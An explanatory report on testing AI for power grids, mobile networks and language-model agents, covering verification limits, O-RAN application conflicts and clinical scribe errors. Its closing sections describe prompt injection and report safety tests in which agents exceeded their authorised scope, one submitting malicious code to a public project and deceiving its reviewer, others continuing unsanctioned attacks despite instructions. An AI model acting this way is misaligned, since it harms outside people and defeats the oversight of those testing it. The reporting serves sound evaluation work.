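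Even if a network is proven to keep its output within a limit, wrong sensor data can make that output wrong for the real grid. Suppose the demand in towns a and b is 1.0 each, but a faulty meter reports 0.5 for town a. The small network then gives y = 0.3 instead of 0.6. This output satisfies the limit, as the proof guarantees, but it is calculated for the wrong demand. ERCOT found that wrong inputs to its dispatch program caused most of the pricing anomalies in its market, and that some of these inputs could go undetected for more than six months.

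A proof also assumes a particular grid layout. If a storm brings down a line, power divides differently among the remaining lines, so a voltage pattern that was safe may overload equipment. The operator has to verify the model again for the new layout or stop using it until the line is restored.

Finally, a proof covers only the limits in the specification. The limits in these studies apply to a steady grid at a single moment. Giraud and colleagues leave ramp limits, which restrict how quickly generators can change their output, for later work. A neural network could satisfy every verified limit and still schedule a power station to double its output in five minutes when it needs an hour. The verified limits also do not cover the millisecond distortions that tripped solar inverters in California and Texas.

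### Asking the same question in different ways

Engineers can also test a model without knowing the right answer. They describe the same grid to it in two equivalent ways and check that its answers agree. Software testers call this *metamorphic testing*.

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair wrote 13 such tests. In one they renumbered the buses, and in another they reversed the direction in which the file listed a line. They ran the tests on two trained models that developers had released and on 15 untrained ones, which they included to check whether a model's design alone guarantees consistency. All 17 failed at least six tests. When they relaxed the tolerance from a millionth to a thousandth of a unit, all 17 still failed at least four.

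For GridSFM-Open, one of the released models, reordering the input rows alone changed the cost of the recommended dispatch by a median of 23.4%. The researchers traced the inconsistencies to a programming error in how the model numbers lines and to three other choices in how it prepares data, but they have not tested a repaired version. Different answers do not prove that either one breaks a limit, because a grid can have several valid solutions. Still, an operator would not expect a routine reorganisation of the network database to change the model's dispatch advice. The operator can run these tests before buying because they do not require access to the model's weights.

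### Replay, simulation and hardware tests

Proofs and consistency tests examine the model alone. Operators also need to know how it behaves with real data and equipment.

*Replay* feeds a model records of past events, such as heatwaves, ice storms and the sudden loss of a power station. It works well for forecasts because a forecast does not change the weather. As in a hospital's retrospective test, the records must contain only what operators knew at the time, so engineers should replay a storm with the previous day's weather forecast, not the temperatures recorded later.

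A model that changes the grid needs to be tested in a simulation that responds to its decisions. Engineers can then disconnect lines, delay measurements or give the model false ones, which they would not try on a live grid. But Grid2Op, the simulator used in the topology research, treats any action that would cut off a generator or a customer as invalid, so tests there do not show that a model would avoid such an action without that protection.

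Simulating a grid can reveal problems that testing a single model would miss. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations in which they gradually increased the number of operators with AI. The grid's overall performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves. The value of such results depends on how accurately the simulation models the grid. POWER Magazine's *AI-Powered Grid Management* reports that five grid operators in Germany are helping researchers test AI-generated *digital twins*, or virtual copies of real grids. Operators would have to compare such a copy with recorded disturbances before using it to test another AI component.

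In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, engineers connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The computer sends the signals that sensors would, the controller responds, and its commands alter the simulated grid. The test can reveal that a model produces its output too late on substation hardware or treats kilovolts as volts, and it can show what the controller does when a message never arrives. Because real-time simulation takes a lot of computing power, the test usually covers part of a grid in detail and simplifies the rest.

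There is good reason to test a model on the equipment that will run it, because an unchanged model can behave differently on another computer. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair trained some of their networks on a graphics processor and evaluated them on an ordinary one. The software on the two processors produced different, though mathematically valid, solutions to one step of the data preparation. With the same weights, the average error of one design rose from 0.0125 to 0.0885.

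### Advisory trials and power-flow checks

After these tests, an operator can let the model advise people without giving it control, which is how GridOptions works. The topology assistant in the 2022 AlphaZero study produced its suggestions in less than a second, which leaves operators time to examine them. During the trial, the operator should record every suggestion, including the rejected ones, and calculate what each would have done to the grid. If it records only the accepted suggestions, the results will mostly reflect the operators' judgement and give a poor idea of how the model would perform alone.

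A conventional power-flow calculation can check each suggestion before anyone acts on it. It uses the proposed generator settings to calculate the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line, which is much easier than finding the best settings. For the city with the 60 MW line, it would show that drawing 62 MW from the distant plant would overload the line by 2 MW.

The check finds a breach but does not repair it. Here the operator can repair it simply by shifting 2 MW of generation from the distant plant to the city. On a large grid, relieving one line may overload another, so the operator can give the network's answer to a conventional optimisation program as a starting point. The program adjusts the answer until it satisfies the limits or reports that it has failed. If it fails, the operator needs another safe plan.

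Checking uses up much of the time that the network saves. In the study by Giraud and colleagues, the design that relied on a power-flow program was at most 140 times faster than the full calculation, while the design that skipped it was thousands of times faster. For a planning study of a million scenarios, engineers might use the faster design to find the most worrying cases and check only those, although they would miss any dangerous case that the network wrongly rated as safe. For settings that go to real generators, a speed-up of 40 to 140 times is still large, and the check catches breaches of physical limits that the average error doesn't show. The check can't catch a faulty meter or an outdated map of the grid if it uses the same data as the network, so operators need to compare those inputs with independent measurements.

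## Telecom networks: automated functions that work alone and conflict together

Most of the grid tests examine one model at a time, but in a mobile network, several automated functions from different companies may adjust the same radio equipment within seconds of each other. Testing each function separately doesn't establish the combination claim, which is that the functions work properly together.

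### Where AI runs in a mobile network

The *radio access network*, or RAN, consists of the base stations that connect phones to the rest of the network. Each base station covers one or more areas called *cells*. The fastest AI functions run inside the base station or the phone. A modern base station concentrates its signal into narrow beams, and a model can predict the best beam for a phone from measurements of only a few. Phones also send the base station *channel state information*, which describes how the surroundings are altering the radio signal. They typically send it every 40 to 160 milliseconds, according to *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025). A moving phone's report may therefore be out of date when the base station uses it. A model can predict how the channel will change, or compress the report so that it uses less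 capacity.

Other functions work more slowly. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, writes specifications for controllers that can run optimisation programs from any vendor. Programs called *xApps* act every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. *rApps* take longer than a second, and typically work over minutes to hours, according to RCR Wireless' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). Both can balance load between cells, save energy or divide capacity among customers. Operators also use AI to find faults and plan network changes.

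Fault detection and rApps are the furthest along in live networks. AT&T has run another company's rApp on its live network since 2025. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* reports that Verizon has used its own rApp to automate handovers for home broadband customers and plans to install Ericsson's controller nationwide in 2026. Verizon will then test other rApps that detect anomalies and explain their causes. Virgin Media O2 is extending AI fault prediction from its fixed network to its mobile network, with engineers still overseeing it. Computer Weekly's *Virgin Media O2 accelerates automation across mobile network* reports that the technology cut repair times on the fixed network by more than a third, but the figure appears to be Virgin Media O2's own.

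AI inside the radio link is mostly still in trials. Ethio Telecom and the Chinese vendor ZTE have a "pre-commercial" system that schedules beams, and Batelco in Bahrain is about to try an Ericsson model that adjusts how fast a base station sends data. Singtel has tested AI radio functions on its live network in Singapore, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)*. A more ambitious plan is to run base-station software on the graphics processors used for AI. IEEE ComSoc's *AI-RAN Reality Check* (2026) found no announced commercial deployment of this as of March.

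### How O-RAN classifies conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance divides conflicts between applications into three types. The examples of indirect and implicit conflicts below come from *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026).

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two applications want different values for the same setting | One raises a cell's transmit power while another lowers it |
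| Indirect | They change different settings, but engineers know that one setting affects the other application's goal | One tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and more calls drop for an application that manages handovers |
| Implicit | They change different settings, and nobody has recorded the link between them | One moves phones into neighbouring cells while another cuts those cells' power to save energy |

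Whether a conflict is indirect or implicit depends on what engineers know. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) defines an implicit conflict as an effect on performance that is missing from the operator's list of known relations. Once someone adds the relation to the list, the conflict becomes indirect. Implicit conflicts are therefore the hardest to detect, because a program that only looks up known relations cannot find them.

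### Two cells that never settle

Suppose two neighbouring cells, A and B, have equal capacity. A is at 70% load and B is at 20%. An energy saver shuts down any cell at 20% or below, and its phones move to the neighbour. When a cell goes above 70%, a load balancer reopens a closed neighbour and moves 20 points of load to it.

| Step | Action | Load on A | Load on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 70% | 20% |
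| 1 | The energy saver shuts B | 90% | Off |
| 2 | The load balancer reopens B and moves 20 points | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | The energy saver shuts B | 90% | Off |

The cycle continues as long as the loads stay the same. If each function acts once a minute, B shuts down 60 times an hour, and traffic equal to a fifth of A's capacity moves back and forth each time. Customers may lose calls during the moves, and the shutdowns save much less energy than the operator expected.

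Yet both functions meet their specifications. The energy saver shuts down a cell at 20%, and the load balancer relieves a cell at 90%. An engineer who tested the energy saver alone would see B shut down and stay shut. Tested alone, the load balancer would do nothing, because 70% is not above its limit.

Testing both functions together could also miss the problem if the network was quiet at the time. With A at 45% and B at 20%, shutting down B raises A to only 65%, so the load balancer does not react and B stays off. The cycle occurs only when B is at 20% or below and the two loads add up to more than 70%. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) points out that changing network conditions can also bring real applications into conflict, even though O-RAN requires developers to train and validate their models before deployment.

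The operator could make the energy saver wait half an hour before shutting a reopened cell, which would slow the cycle to about two shutdowns an hour but not end it. A better rule would shut B only if A would stay at or below 70% afterwards. That 70% is the load balancer's limit, so the company that wrote the energy saver could not have included this rule without knowing what else the operator was running.

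O-RAN would probably classify this as a direct conflict, because both functions control whether B is on. But their commands arrive at different times, and each makes sense when it arrives. A detector that compares only simultaneous commands would miss the conflict, so detectors also have to compare each command with recent ones.

### Conflicts in an emulator

Researchers have produced the same kind of oscillation with working applications. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) tested xApps on Colosseum, an emulator that runs real base-station software but imitates the radio signals. One xApp tried to maximise download speed and another tried to save energy, and both controlled how many *resource blocks*, the units of radio capacity, a group of users received. Alone, the speed application delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy saver kept usage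 to about 5 of the 50 blocks. When both ran together, speed fell by about half and they used more blocks than the energy saver did alone, so neither achieved its goal. Speed also fell by 16% when applications with similar goals ran together, so an operator cannot rule out a conflict by comparing their goals.

PACIFISTA runs each application alone in a test environment and records the distribution of settings it chooses. If two distributions differ greatly, it warns the operator before both go live. The warning does not predict how badly service will suffer, which depends partly on how often each application acts. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, estimate the combined distribution as a weighted average of the separate ones. The weight of application i is

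wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ(1/τⱼ),

where τ is the time between its commands. If one application acts every 0.1 seconds and another every 5 seconds, the faster one gets a weight of 98% and almost always prevails. If both act every second, each gets 50% and the setting may oscillate. Even then, small differences in timing matter. If one command stays in force for 0.8 seconds and the other for 0.2, the weights should be 80% and 20%.

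The researchers report that, in an emulated network with one base station and three phones, the method accurately predicted performance at timings they had not tested. The method assumes that neither application changes its decisions much in response to the other. In the two-cell example with A at 45%, it would predict a conflict because the energy saver alone leaves B off and the load balancer alone leaves it on, but B would stay off when both run. Such a method is useful for choosing which pairs of applications to test together, but it can't replace testing them.

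### Conflicts on real radio equipment

Few studies have used real radio signals. Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, compare their work with six earlier studies. One analysed an example on paper, three used simulators, and two used small testbeds, one with a single phone and the other with three. None of the experiments described here ran on a network with paying customers.

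*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at an O-RAN Alliance-approved centre near Washington. Three Samsung phones shared one base station, which divided its capacity between a priority group and an ordinary group. One xApp favoured the priority group, while the other split capacity evenly. With one phone in each group, both xApps calculated a 50–50 split, so they did not conflict. When a second phone joined the priority group, the first xApp calculated a 58% share for that group while the other still calculated 50%, and each sent its own figure every ten seconds.

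This difference of eight percentage points made service very unstable. In one run, a phone's download speed repeatedly swung by a factor of more than two. The researchers then added a controller that rejected the even-split application's commands whenever the two applications conflicted. The standard deviation of download speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second over ten runs without the controller and 0.65 over ten runs with it, a 78% reduction.

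The controller resolved the conflict by overriding one application, so that application stopped doing what the operator had configured it to do. That may be the right choice if the operator has decided which goal matters more. It is harder to justify when the two applications protect different customers and neither should always take priority.

Sinha and colleagues tested five phones on one base station, with customers divided into three groups. A slicing application moved capacity between the groups, and its rules prevented it from allocating more than 100% of the cell. They then added a scheduler that guaranteed one phone in each group 40% of the cell. These guarantees added up to 120%, and each was more than the slicing application ever gave a whole group (at most 39%). A property that one function has by design can therefore fail once another function shares the same resource.

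In 17 minutes, their detector logged 147 direct conflicts, 49 indirect ones and 11 implicit ones. These counts do not measure how common conflicts are in practice. The researchers chose settings that made the direct and indirect conflicts unavoidable, and the detector ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so the length of the run largely determined the count. They defined an implicit conflict as four or more changes to a group's share in a short period. A detector using that definition could catch the two-cell cycle, although O-RAN defines it as a direct conflict.

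The testbed also revealed a problem unrelated to conflicts. The slicing application set a maximum share for each group, but the groups exceeded it in 13% of measurements during one period and 39% during a busier one. Sinha and colleagues concluded that this version of the base-station software treats the maximum as a weight, not a hard limit. They estimated usage from data rates, so measurement error may account for some of the excess, but an operator who read "maximum 33%" on the settings page would still have been misled.

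### Finding conflicts among many applications

Checking every pair of applications quickly becomes a large task. Wadud and colleagues calculate that 20 applications sharing five settings give about 10,000 combinations to check in every control period. They instead trained neural networks to classify conflicts, using generated data for 5 to 50 applications. They tested this method in a simulation that used real cell positions in Dublin, with an energy saver and a handover application. It was 3.2 times as fast as fixed rules and almost perfectly accurate.

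A program generated the training data by creating conflicts according to relations the researchers had specified. High accuracy on such data shows that the networks learned those relations, but it is weak evidence that they would find one nobody had thought of. Wadud and colleagues used generated data because real examples are hard to get. Most xApps are not open source, and operators cannot provoke every kind of conflict on a network that people depend on.

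Standards so far cover only part of the problem. The O-RAN Alliance's first technical report on resolving conflicts deals only with conflicts between xApps (*74 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since July 2024*), but energy savers are often rApps. The open-source controller's conflict manager supports only direct conflicts, according to the O-RAN Software Community. *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing* (Akman and Oliver, 2024) describes an energy-saving rApp from one company and a traffic-steering xApp from another, a set-up much like the two functions that conflict over cell B. *COMIX* (2025) calls a clash between an rApp and an xApp a vertical conflict, and also warns of conflicts between controllers that manage neighbouring base stations. In 2025 the O-RAN Alliance published a first study of conflicts between the policies that the slower controller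 sends to the faster one (*60 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2025*).

### Replacing a model in the radio link

The models inside phones and base stations need a different kind of management, because conditions can change within seconds when a phone moves. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards, has developed procedures for this, which it calls *life-cycle management*. They work as follows:

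1. *Identification*: the phone and the network agree on which model or AI function they are referring to.
2. *Activation*: the network turns it on if the conditions suit it.
3. *Monitoring*: the network compares its predictions with measurements.
4. *Switching*: the network changes to another model if that one would suit the conditions better.
5. *Fallback*: the network returns to the conventional method without AI.

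In 2025, as part of Release 19, 3GPP completed the main standards for models that run entirely on one side of the radio link. They cover beam selection, channel prediction and locating phones. Work on the related phone tests continued in 2026.

To monitor beam selection, the network can count how often the model's top few predictions include the beam that turns out to be best. If the best beam is among the top three in 45 of the last 50 checks, the model's accuracy is 90%. But each check uses some of the capacity that the model was meant to save. Suppose a base station has 32 beams and the model needs measurements of only eight, which saves 75% of the measurements. If the base station measures all 32 in every tenth round to check the model, it averages 10.4 measurements per round, and the saving falls to 67.5%.

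For channel prediction, the standard measure compares the predicted direction in which the base station should aim its signal, ŵ, with the correct direction, w:

similarity = |ŵᴴw|² / (‖ŵ‖² ‖w‖²).

It equals 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. Huang and colleagues used this measure in a simulation of channel compression. They trained one model for small urban cells and another for large ones, then changed the surroundings from small cells to large. Switching to the second model improved the similarity by about 10% compared with keeping the first.

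The result also revealed a weakness in monitoring performance alone. Signals in the large cells were simpler, so similarity could rise after the change even if the network kept the wrong model. An alarm triggered by a drop in performance would not go off, although a better model was available. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the inputs as well. A performance alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong with the model, because a weak signal can make predictions worse. Switching models will not help in that case.

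Switching between models can itself cause oscillation. If two models perform about equally well at the edge of a city centre, small changes could make the network alternate between them. Huang and colleagues suggest switching only when the other model is clearly better, but say that choosing the margin is still an open problem. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026) notes that the standards provide ways to switch models or fall back, but are much less explicit about how quickly this must happen once monitoring shows that a model is unreliable.

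### Half a model in the phone and half in the base station

Compressing channel reports requires two models. An encoder in the phone turns the report into a short code, and a decoder in the base station reconstructs the report from it. This works only if both models use the same meanings for the codes. Suppose one company's encoder uses 01 to mean that the signal should go left, while another company's decoder uses 01 to mean right. Each may work perfectly with its own company's matching model, but together they would aim the signal away from the phone.

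Training both halves together gives the best results but is impractical when competing companies make the phones and base stations. 3GPP has concentrated on letting the companies train their halves separately. It could publish a reference model, so that phone makers train their encoders with a standard decoder and network vendors train their decoders with a standard encoder. Or the companies could exchange examples of channel reports with the codes that represent them. Either way, an identifier confirms that the two halves came from the same reference or set of examples.

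With ten encoders and five decoders, there are 50 pairs to test. A common reference reduces this to 15 tests, one for each encoder and decoder. But an encoder and a decoder that each work well with the reference can still work less well together if their small errors add up. Huang and colleagues propose choosing a reference partly by how well it works with partners of different designs. They also note that a fixed reference may delay the use of better designs, because the standard would have to change first.

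Monitoring is also difficult because it requires comparing the phone's full measurement of the channel with the base station's reconstruction, and neither device has both. The phone could run its own copy of the decoder to find the error, but decoders are complex, so this would take a lot of computation. 3GPP's work on these models is due to continue through 2027, so operators can't yet assume that a standard procedure will detect a bad match.

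### What tests before launch can catch

*Conformance tests* check whether a product follows a standard, for example by sending the right messages in the right format. The first O-RAN test specification for the interface that rApps use contained one procedure, which checks whether a service can register. That test can catch an rApp that cannot connect to the controller, but it would not catch an energy-saving rApp that connects correctly and then shuts down a cell its neighbour needs.

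As on the grid, a digital twin of the network can show how an application behaves before it reaches customers. The Thai operator True is using a twin to plan and improve its 5G network, and COMIX uses one to test solutions to conflicts before applying them. Most evidence that twins catch faults comes from research set-ups such as the Colosseum emulator, where conflicting applications can be observed safely. There is much less evidence about how many of a live network's faults a twin would reveal.

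The answer depends partly on how well the twin imitates the network. In the simulation by Sinha and colleagues, traffic rose and fell smoothly, and the slicing application made clean adjustments. With real phones, usage jumped by tens of percentage points from one cycle to the next, so spare capacity appeared and disappeared faster. A twin that enforced each group's maximum exactly would also have hidden that the base station did not enforce it exactly. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes a method that considers the twin's accuracy when choosing how to resolve a conflict.

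Operators already introduce some of these functions in stages. Verizon ran its own rApp on an initial installation before deciding to extend the controller nationwide. An rApp written by generative AI was launched on AT&T's test network, according to the headline of 6GWorld's *Aira's GenAI-Built rApp Launches on AT&T's Test Network*, but the article also calls this a live deployment. Neither company appears to have published how many faults it found in the early stages.

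A staged rollout can reveal a conflict like the one between A and B only if the trial includes both cells and both functions and lasts through busy hours. If the operator tries the energy saver in a quiet suburb, or before installing the load balancer, the trial will succeed and the cycle will begin later. Updates can also change the outcome, because each one creates a combination that the operator has not tested. Analysys Mason's *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (2026), which draws on a survey of 50 large operators, reports a widespread expectation that vendors will supply rApps as a service and update their models continually.

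*Rollback*, a return to an earlier version or to the method without AI, limits the damage from faults that tests miss. But restoring the old software does not restore the old settings. If an engineer removes the energy saver while B is off, B stays off until something else turns it back on, so the operator has to save the settings along with the software and practise restoring both. Even a quick rollback may not end an outage quickly, as AT&T found in 2024 when millions of phones tried to reconnect at once.

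### Reports of failures in live networks

No operator or regulator appears to have publicly traced a failure in a live mobile network to an AI function, though some press reports have blamed AI. On 14 January 2026, a Verizon outage lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). ABC Money's *Inside The Verizon Outage That Was Caused By A Single Line* (2026) blamed a line of AI-generated code but cited no evidence. Verizon's statement, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'* (2026), mentioned a software issue and a review, but not AI. Telstra's nationwide mobile outage in Australia in 2026 had a conventional cause. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T* reports that software on a time server failed after Telstra ignored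 a supplier's warning to upgrade it.

The lack of confirmed incidents is only weak evidence that AI functions work well together. Many of these functions are new or still in trials, and operators rarely publish the causes of small faults. A conflict may also go unnoticed because it doesn't look like an outage. In the experiment by Sultana and colleagues, average download speed was 14.2 megabits per second with the conflict and 15.1 without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. An operator who looked only at average speed could easily have missed the conflict, even though customers' speeds were rising and falling every few seconds.

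## Language models and agents that are configured by written instructions

The energy saver in the two-cell example has a limit of 20%, and software compares each cell's load with that number before acting. Operators write many of a language model's limits as sentences, and nothing compares the model's output with those sentences unless someone adds a separate check.

Suppose a phone company installs an agent to handle fault reports. The agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the line, searches the repair manual, then restarts equipment or books an engineer. The company supplies a *prompt*, a text that accompanies every task, which includes the instruction "Do not restart equipment that serves more than 500 customers." The prompt is part of the configuration, like the scan model's threshold of 0.10, but it controls behaviour much less tightly.

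### Instructions and permissions

A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it uses all the text it has received, here the company's instructions, the customer's complaint and pages of the manual, to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. The instruction about 500 customers makes a command to restart a large cabinet much less likely, but not impossible.

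A permission is a rule enforced by software separate from the model. For example, every restart command might have to pass through a gateway program that looks up how many customers the equipment serves and blocks the command if the number is above 500. That limit holds whatever text the model produces, as long as the gateway works and the agent has no other way to reach the equipment.

A small test can easily miss forbidden actions that an instruction makes rare but doesn't prevent. If the instruction cuts forbidden restarts from 5% of tasks to 0.1%, a company that tries 100 tasks will probably see none. With 20,000 fault reports a month, it should expect about 20 forbidden restarts a month.

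Some limits are easy to turn into permissions, but others have no enforceable form:

| Limit | What can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Read only the record of the customer who reported the fault | The database refuses the agent's account any other record |
| Restart nothing that serves more than 500 customers | The gateway refuses the command |
| Promise no compensation | A filter catches some wordings, and an employee can read replies before they go out |
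| Give the right repair steps for this cabinet | No permission can, so someone has to check the answer |

Operators can also wrongly assume that an agent's instructions limit what it can access. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, discusses several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems during security tests. In some, the instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left a real route to the internet open.

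### Why the same instructions can give different results

The software that runs a language model usually picks each piece of text at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how much chance there is in the choice. If the model gives option i a probability of pᵢ, the software picks it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose a draft medical note reads "the patient should" so far, and the model assigns a probability of 80% to "stop", the correct next word, and 20% to "continue". At a temperature of 1, one draft in five has the wrong word. At 0.5, about 6% do. Close to zero, the software always picks the more likely word. This makes the drafts repeatable, but if the model had assigned 60% to the wrong word, every draft at that setting would be wrong.

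*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that the wording of the prompt was crucial to the quality of the notes, and that different models produced different notes from the same prompt. Instructions can also be less clear than they look. If the phone company writes "Do not restart equipment without approval", it may not have considered a customer who ends a complaint with "I approve".

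A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in the data can act as an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by writing instructions into the text the model reads, such as a customer's complaint to a phone company. Security engineers call this *prompt injection*, and CISA and its partners list it among the risks of AI in industrial systems.

Vendors train their models to resist prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, reports that the model resisted 99.79% of injected instructions in automated tests, up from 96.23%. About one attempt in 480 still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

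A vendor can also change the model behind a service without changing the name. According to the same system card, its comparison figures for OpenAI's older models may come from later versions and may differ from the figures at launch. Tests can also be wrong. In September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original evaluations.

### Errors in clinical notes

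An *AI scribe* records a conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts the note for the medical record. The note should include what matters from the visit and nothing invented. Koenecke and colleagues described the problem of invented text in speech transcription in 2024, before these products spread.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a live pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. The doctors found that 18% of the rated drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% included real information from the conversation by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person. In 5.3% of the rated drafts, at least one error could have caused serious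 harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error. The rated drafts may not have been typical, because the doctors were volunteers and most rated fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for. The doctors probably also missed some errors, because they rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and would not notice that a draft omitted a symptom they had forgotten.

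The hospital relied on doctors to correct the drafts. In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes unchanged. If unedited drafts were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 drafts went into the record with one. The real number may be lower, since doctors probably left good drafts alone more often than bad ones. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another.

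Other studies report much lower error rates, partly because they count errors differently. *Beyond human ears* cites rates of invented content of around 1% to 3%, but notes that some researchers count only false facts while others include omissions and inconsistencies. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per item or per patient history. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication interviews and found errors in 46 of 2,160 items, or about 2%. One error was recording a prawn allergy as no known allergies. If each item in a 20-item history had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of the histories would contain at least one error.

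Doctors' own notes also have flaws. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by an AI scribe for the same appointment. The scribe's notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83) but higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). Eighteen pairs are too few to show whether the scribe was really less accurate. Omissions seem common across products, though. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found at least one omission from each.

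Hospitals have to judge scribes by their output because vendors keep the models secret, as *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* points out. The most informative tests compare that output with a recording. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, medical experts wrote notes for 97 recorded visits, and two evaluators scored each expert note and each AI note. This takes far more work than the survey at Davis, which took doctors a median of 38 seconds. A hospital could use the survey for most notes and check a small sample against recordings.

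Summaries of existing records need a similar test. A reviewer can find made-up statements by checking each statement in the summary against the record, but has to read the whole record to find omissions.

### Assistants for grid and telecom operators

Grid and telecom operators cannot use the hospitals' error rates to judge their own assistants, which do different work. CISA and its partners mention maintenance schedules, routine tasks and decision support as uses of language models, but advise against using them for safety decisions in operational technology.

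An assistant that uses manuals to answer questions can make the same kinds of errors as an AI scribe. It might invent a voltage setting, leave out the step that isolates a line, or quote the instructions for a different transformer. An operator can measure these errors by testing the assistant on past questions whose answers the operator's engineers agree on. The results should list each kind of error separately, so that an error that can kill someone, such as a missing isolation step, isn't counted the same as a clumsy sentence.

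An agent that carries out a whole procedure can fail at any step. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete a 12-step procedure without an error only 78% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them. A vendor's success rate for single steps or single questions can therefore make an agent look much more reliable than it will be in use.

Conventional software can catch some of these errors. CISA and its partners suggest error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. On a grid, a power-flow calculation can test a proposed switching plan, and a telecom operator can reject an antenna tilt outside the equipment's range. But a valid command can still go to the wrong cabinet, and to find that error someone has to compare the command with the fault report.

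### Agents that went beyond their authorised scope

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network. It left them connected to the internet and switched off the *cyber classifiers*, the filters that developers use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and tried to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

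Nine of the ten runs were among 43 with Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, and the other was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers are not reliable failure rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which made the challenge appear impossible to solve within scope, but some agents left the scope even with correct instructions.

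According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI meant to confine their attacks to the simulated network. It had provided the internet connection so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. But the connection also let them reach real people and organisations, and AISI had not specifically forbidden this.

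More explicit instructions do not always solve the problem. In a separate set of AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Some attacks continued even after AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

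The two models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own test, where GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes these figures. Both results can be correct, because the two organisations used different tests. An operator therefore can't rely on a vendor's score for staying within scope, just as a hospital can't assume that a sepsis model's AUROC will hold on its own wards.

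OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, which is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Misbehaviour counted as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that less serious flags were almost equally common for both models. An operator also cannot tell from a comparison between two models how many cases to expect. If an agent misbehaved seriously in only one task in 2,000, the phone company's 20,000 fault reports a month would still produce about ten cases.

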